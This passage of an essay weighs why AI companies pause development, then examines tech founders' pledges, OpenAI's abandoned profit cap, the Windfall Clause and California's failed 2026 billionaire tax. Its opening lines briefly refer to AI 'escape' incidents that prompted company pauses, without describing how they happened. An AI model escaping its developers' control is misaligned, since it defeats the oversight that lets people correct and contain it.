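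OpenAI's pauses look mostly like reactions to incidents. They followed specific failures or warning signs, and the September pause ended once the company had made specific repairs. If the company pauses mainly in response to incidents, its next pause will follow the next escape, and it won't pause in a year without incidents. Incidents explain Anthropic's November delay less well, although the attack on Hugging Face was one of the two reasons Amodei gave in September for wanting to slow down.

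Fear of liability is a poor explanation of Amodei's proposals, though it may have contributed to the pauses. A company that mainly feared lawsuits would want a law that protected it in court if it followed the rules, but Amodei has written that compliance should not shield AI companies from liability. The explanation would become more plausible if AI companies offered to support a federal law in return for protection from lawsuits.

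Others suspect that the leading companies want rules that suit them. Karpf notes that when Anthropic called for a slowdown, it was preparing to sell shares and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made the common complaint that such rules protect incumbents. Rules for frontier companies spare small ones at first, but they would bind a newcomer as soon as it caught up.

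This explanation predicts that a company's support for a slowdown will depend on whether it is ahead. If Google took a clear lead, Anthropic should lose interest in limits that preserved the companies' ranking, and Google should start to support them. Leading companies should also oppose rules that helped others catch up. One detail of Anthropic's conduct counts against this explanation. Its 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so if a law copied that condition, a trailing company could catch up without waiting.

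If the companies are sincerely worried, they should be willing to give up more as the danger grows. Anthropic would lengthen its 14-day wait before Congress acts, and OpenAI would give evaluators the access that Altman promised. Both would keep supporting a law even after learning that a regulator might use it to block one of their own models. They may soon have to show whether they would, because Democrats won control of Congress in November. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, this improves the chances of a law, although Trump could veto it. Leading the Future intends to keep spending in 2028.

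These motives can coexist, and so far they have mostly led to the same decisions, so we can learn little from the companies' conduct about which is strongest. We may learn more in January 2027. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its safeguards by then and a rival is about to overtake it, Amodei's November promise would require the company to delay longer, but the policy it adopted in February would allow it to go ahead.

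## Pledges, profit caps and taxes among technology founders

Slowing down delays a company, but its owners keep whatever it eventually earns. To judge whether they would share those earnings, we can look at what technology founders say about redistribution, what they have promised to give away, and what some of them did in 2026 when California tried to tax their wealth.

### What founders say they want

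Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, surveyed nearly 700 technology entrepreneurs, whose companies had together raised more than $19.6 billion. They compared the entrepreneurs with over 1,100 campaign donors and with wealthy members of the public. On redistribution, the entrepreneurs were typically at least as liberal as Democratic voters and donors, and more liberal than other millionaires. On regulation, their views closely resembled those of Republican donors.

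Technology founders probably disliked regulation before they were rich, so their opposition may not come only from owning companies that regulators would restrict. The researchers found many of the same views among computer science students at Stanford, who mostly had no companies to protect, but not among biology students. In survey experiments, they also traced some of the opposition to a favourable view of markets and entrepreneurship. The comparison with students isn't perfect, because a computer science student at Stanford may well expect to own a company one day.

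People can tell a researcher that they favour redistribution without giving up any money. An experiment on another American elite, described in *Economic Inequality* from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, used real choices about money. Fisman, Jakiela, Kariv and Markovits studied 208 Yale Law School students in 2007, 2010 and 2013. Each student repeatedly divided money with another person, and the cost of giving changed from one decision to the next.

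Suppose a student has ten tokens, each worth $1 to her if she keeps it and $3 to another person if she gives it away. If she wants equality, she gives away 2.5 tokens, and each person gets $7.50. If she cares about both equally but wants the largest total, she gives away all ten, and the other person gets $30. If the values are reversed, so that a token is worth $3 to her and $1 to the other person, she gives away 7.5 tokens for equality and keeps everything for the largest total. Her choices as the token values change therefore show how she weighs equality against efficiency, separately from how selfish she is.

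Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2014), in *The Distributional Preferences of Americans*, describe such choices with a formula of this type:

```
U = [ a × s^r  +  (1 - a) × o^r ]^(1/r)
```

Here s is what the person keeps, o is what the other person gets, and a is the weight she puts on herself, from 0.5 for someone impartial to 1 for someone purely selfish. She leans towards efficiency if r is above 0 and towards equality if it is below 0.

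The Yale law students favoured efficiency over equality by four to one, according to Boston University. The ratio was about three to two among Berkeley undergraduates, and American adults split evenly. *Study suggests elite in US favor efficiency over equality* (2015) reports that the Yale students were also much more likely to make purely selfish choices. Yet they overwhelmingly identified as Democrats, according to ABA Journal's *Study of Yale law students helps explain economic inequality, authors say*. These choices probably bear on politics, because they predicted political decisions in the study of ordinary Americans.

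The result is a reason to give less weight to what founders say in surveys, although law students aren't technology founders. A rich Democrat may sincerely support redistribution in general and still oppose a particular tax because he thinks it would shrink the economy, a belief that also suits his financial interests. A preference for efficiency isn't the same as stinginess, though, since it leads people to give more when giving does a lot of good.

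### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI promised to share its profits before it had any. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2019 it set up a company that could take outside investment but capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive $1 billion, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history.

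OpenAI weakened the promise as that became more likely. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would increase it more than sixfold in ten years. In May 2025 Sam Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate the technology, but not in a world with many strong competitors. In October OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, then worth roughly $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

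Whether the public lost by this depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors and employees could have collected $1 trillion in total before reaching their caps. This figure is invented, and the table excludes the warrant and any later dilution of the foundation's stake.

| Total to share out | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
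| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The stake pays the non-profit more than the cap would until the total reaches about $1.35 trillion, and less after that. So the foundation gained a large and fairly dependable fortune, but gave up most of what it would have received in an overwhelming victory, which was the outcome the cap was meant for. Altman's reason would be a good one if such a victory had become impossible, but then keeping the cap would have cost investors nothing.

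OpenAI had a strong reason to make the change quickly, because part of a large investment by the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on it. OpenAI had first planned to free the company from the non-profit's control, but it dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who protect charitable assets. The foundation still appoints the company's board. This institutional check therefore preserved some of the non-profit's formal power, although the profit cap was still removed.

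### A promise that nobody signed

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any extraordinary profits. They set the threshold as a share of world output, so a company with large but not extraordinary profits would owe nothing.

Suppose a company promises 20% of its annual earnings above 1% of world output, a threshold of $1.2 trillion if world output is $120 trillion. If it earns $2.2 trillion in a year, it owes $200 billion. The promise costs an expected $2 billion if the chance of such a year is 1%, and $100 billion if the chance is 50%. A company should therefore find it far easier to sign before it expects to win, for the same reason Buchanan and Tullock gave for settling rules early.

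No major AI developer is known to have signed such a clause, even in 2020, when the expected cost would have looked very low. A company that thought a windfall very unlikely had almost nothing to lose by signing, but also little to gain, because few customers or recruits had heard of the idea. Its directors may also have worried that later shareholders would sue. The lack of signatures is therefore weak evidence of greed, and better evidence that companies don't make such promises unprompted, even when they expect them to cost almost nothing.

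Because of the commitment problem, signing the contract might not have achieved much anyway. A company earning 2% of world output could move its profits to an affiliate or fight the contract for years.

### Pledges by founders

Anthropic's founders personally pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. When Amodei reported this, he added that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match those donations. Anthropic was already very valuable by then, so the founders, unlike OpenAI's investors in 2019, had a good idea of what they were promising.

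If a founder worth $10 billion keeps the pledge, he gives away $8 billion and has $2 billion left. The transfer is enormous, but it would hardly change how he lives. No creditor or voter forced him to pledge, so if he pays, the money is a voluntary gift. Until then, the pledge is a statement of intent, which he can make firmer by putting the shares into a charitable fund that can't return them. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, it should be easier to see who is giving.

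Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge for billionaires in 2010, and it gives some idea of what to expect from newer pledges. More than 250 people have signed it, promising to give away most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills, but the promise is not legally binding.

In *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American research group, examined the Americans who signed in the first year. The 32 who were still billionaires had become 283% richer as a group, or 166% after inflation. Among 22 American signers who had died, the institute counted eight who had given away at least half their wealth. The Giving Pledge called the report misleading and its data incomplete.

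Part of this dispute is about arithmetic. Suppose a signer has $4 billion and gives away $2 billion over 15 years, while the rest of his fortune grows to $10 billion. He has given away half of what he had when he signed, but only a sixth of the $12 billion he would otherwise have. A living signer can't have broken the pledge yet, because he can still keep it through his will. Signers who have died are therefore a fairer test, though the sample is only 22 people, estates can take years to settle, and researchers can miss private gifts.

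People also disagree about when money counts as given. The institute estimated that about 80% of the original signers' donations went to private foundations. American law requires these foundations to pay out only about 5% of their assets a year, so one whose investments earn 7% can keep growing indefinitely. The donor can no longer spend the money on himself, but he usually chooses the board that decides where it goes, so he keeps much of the power that came with it.

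MacKenzie Scott, who helped start Amazon with her then-husband, Jeff Bezos, had given away more than $26 billion by the end of 2025, mostly in grants that charities could spend as they liked. Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune in duty-free shops, gave away nearly all of about $8 billion before he died. Nobody threatened either of them, and neither got anything of comparable value in return. Both are clear counterexamples to the claim that the rich share only under pressure, but the Giving Pledge's record suggests that they are unusual even among people who have publicly promised to give away most of their wealth.

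### California's tax on billionaires

A tax takes away a donor's choice of how much to give, when, and to whom. In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% of net worth on anyone worth over $1 billion who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. The tax excluded real estate and most pensions, and 90% of the money would go to healthcare, according to the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*. A healthcare workers' union proposed the tax to replace about $100 billion in federal funding that the state expected to lose over five years.

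Billionaires opposed Proposition 40, California's proposed billionaire tax. Their main committee, Building a Better California, raised more than $333 million, and opponents outspent supporters by about ten to one, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave that committee $102 million, CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reported soon after the vote. Later filings showed that he had given more than $130 million to the opposing committees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026). The union spent about $32 million.

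Brin's donation was small compared with the tax he could have owed. The tax's supporters put his fortune at nearly $300 billion. If that is right, the full 5% would have been almost $15 billion, and spending $130 million would be worthwhile if it cut the tax's chance of becoming law by one percentage point. But Brin left California because of the proposal, so he may not have expected to owe anything. In that case he was spending out of principle, or to discourage similar taxes elsewhere.

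Some technology billionaires reacted differently. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in January 2026 that he was fine with paying the tax. Mark Zuckerberg said he would stay in California for eight years, and made a deal with Meta to help him pay without losing his ownership stake, according to Fox LA's *California Prop. 40 fails*. He was apparently prepared to lose billions of dollars as long as he kept his stake, which fits the distinction between sharing wealth and giving up control.

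The opponents also put two measures on the ballot, either of which could have cancelled the tax by winning more votes than the tax did. Proposition 41 would have restricted new state taxes and required audits of some of them. Proposition 42 would have banned new state taxes on financial assets, business interests and other personal property, but not on real estate.

Voters rejected Proposition 40 by about 52% to 48%. They also rejected Proposition 41 but narrowly passed Proposition 42. Proposition 42's share of the vote fell from 54% in an early count to just over 51% by the time the Associated Press called the result on 13 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets* (2026). These shares may still change slightly before the state certifies the results, which it is due to do by 11 December, according to the California Secretary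 of State's *Election Results* (2026).

### Did the money decide the vote?

Campaigns seem to sway voters more on ballot measures than in general elections between candidates, so the spending could well have mattered. Polls by the University of California, Berkeley, which appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Tax the rich?* (2026) and its later *Support dwindles for wealth tax, voter ID ballot measures, new poll shows*, moved against the tax as the advertisements ran:

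| Proposition 40 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| August poll | 48% | 41% |
| September poll | 45% | 42% |
| Late October poll | 42% | 50% |
| Election | About 48% | About 52% |

However, the tax ended with about the same support as in August. Opposition rose by 11 points, exactly the share of voters who were undecided then. Mark DiCamillo, who ran the polls, said undecided voters tend to vote no, so the tax might have lost even after a quieter campaign. Another poll complicates this reading, because 52% of likely voters in it favoured the tax in mid-September, according to KQED's *California billionaires tax has slim lead in new poll* (2026).

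Voters also heard objections from people they had other reasons to trust. Governor Gavin Newsom and Xavier Becerra, who won the election to succeed him, opposed the tax, as did the California Teachers Association, the building trades unions, Planned Parenthood's state affiliates and the California Medical Association. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's labour federation and supported the tax, said these groups made it harder to pass than if supporters had been fighting only billionaires.

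Newsom feared that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax. The worry was reasonable, because California depends heavily on its richest residents, but estimates of the tax's effect on revenue varied widely. Supporters expected it to raise $100 billion. A Stanford study reported by CBS News estimated about $30 billion, partly because billionaires who had already left held 30% of the wealth the state could have taxed. Opponents claimed that the tax would cost the state $25 billion. The state's Legislative Analyst expected it to raise tens of billions and thought it might reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year, in which case the losses would take at least 25 years to reach $25 billion.

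The economists disagreed too, and Acemoglu, whose work on elites and the vote recurs in this debate, supported the tax. A voter could therefore have opposed it because he believed the governor, not because an advertisement had fooled him. But some advertisements misleadingly described the tax as a step towards taxing ordinary people's retirement savings. The only retirement accounts the tax covered were certain ones with more than $10 million in them, according to Yu, Hwang and Kuang in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*. Opponents replied that the legislature could later extend the tax.

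That fear may explain why about half of voters in households with incomes under $100,000 opposed a tax on roughly 200 billionaires. The hope of getting rich, as modeled by Bénabou and Ok, doesn't explain this, because very few voters can expect to become billionaires. Voters over 65, who are more likely to live on their savings, opposed the tax by about seven to three.

The best evidence that the advertisements against the billionaire tax worked is that they seem to have reduced support for a different tax. Proposition 3, which made permanent an existing surcharge on incomes above about $360,000, faced little organised opposition. Yet its support fell while voters were watching the advertisements, according to Tia Orr of the union SEIU California. She said this caused "some panic at the end", and the unions spent about $80 million to rescue it. Orr had a campaign to justify, but it is hard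 to see why else support would have fallen for a tax voters had already approved twice.

Money also helped the tax's opponents before the main campaign began. The rival measures forced the healthcare union to spend most of its funds gathering signatures, which left little for answering the attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes*. Many voters didn't know that Propositions 41 and 42 were designed to kill the tax, and those who did were significantly more likely to oppose them.

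We can't tell whether Proposition 40 would have passed with equal spending. It needed only two or three more voters in every hundred, so either the money or the governor could have made the difference. The case that money decided the result is stronger for Proposition 42. A little over 1% of voters could have defeated it by switching sides, and it would not have been on the ballot without the billionaires. But spending on this scale didn't guarantee a win, since the same donors backed Proposition 41 and lost.

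### Which taxes the rich resisted

Californians passed Proposition 3 on the same day they rejected the billionaire tax. Voters in Washington upheld a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million, and voters in Colorado adopted a graduated income tax with an 8.4% rate on income over $1 million. Campaigners spent far less on these measures than on California's. Voters in 2026 were willing to tax the rich in some ways, and the rich didn't always strongly oppose it.

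DiCamillo thinks voters distinguish between a familiar tax on income and a new, risky one on assets. Billionaires have a more personal reason to do so. Most of their wealth is in shares, and California doesn't tax the rise in a share's value until the owner sells. A founder whose shares gain $10 billion in a year may have only a few million dollars of taxable income. A 3% surcharge on $5 million of income is at most $150,000, while a 5% tax on a $10 billion fortune is $500 million. A founder could sincerely tell a researcher that he favours higher taxes on the rich, willingly pay the surcharge, and still spend heavily to stop a tax that would cost him thousands of times more.

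A founder could oppose Proposition 40 without rejecting all taxes on wealth. The tax applied to people who had lived in the state before voters approved it, and an owner without much cash might have had to sell shares to pay. But Proposition 42 also bans asset taxes that avoid these faults. Yu and colleagues note that the measure stops Democratic leaders who disliked the details of Proposition 40 from considering a better version. Amodei had advised billionaires to back a good tax before they got a bad one, but the funders of Proposition 42 chose to rule out both.

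A majority of voters could override the billionaires' victory, though the legislature can't. The healthcare union plans to try again in 2028 if the state doesn't replace the lost health funding, and one ballot measure could both repeal the ban that protects billionaires' assets and impose a new tax.
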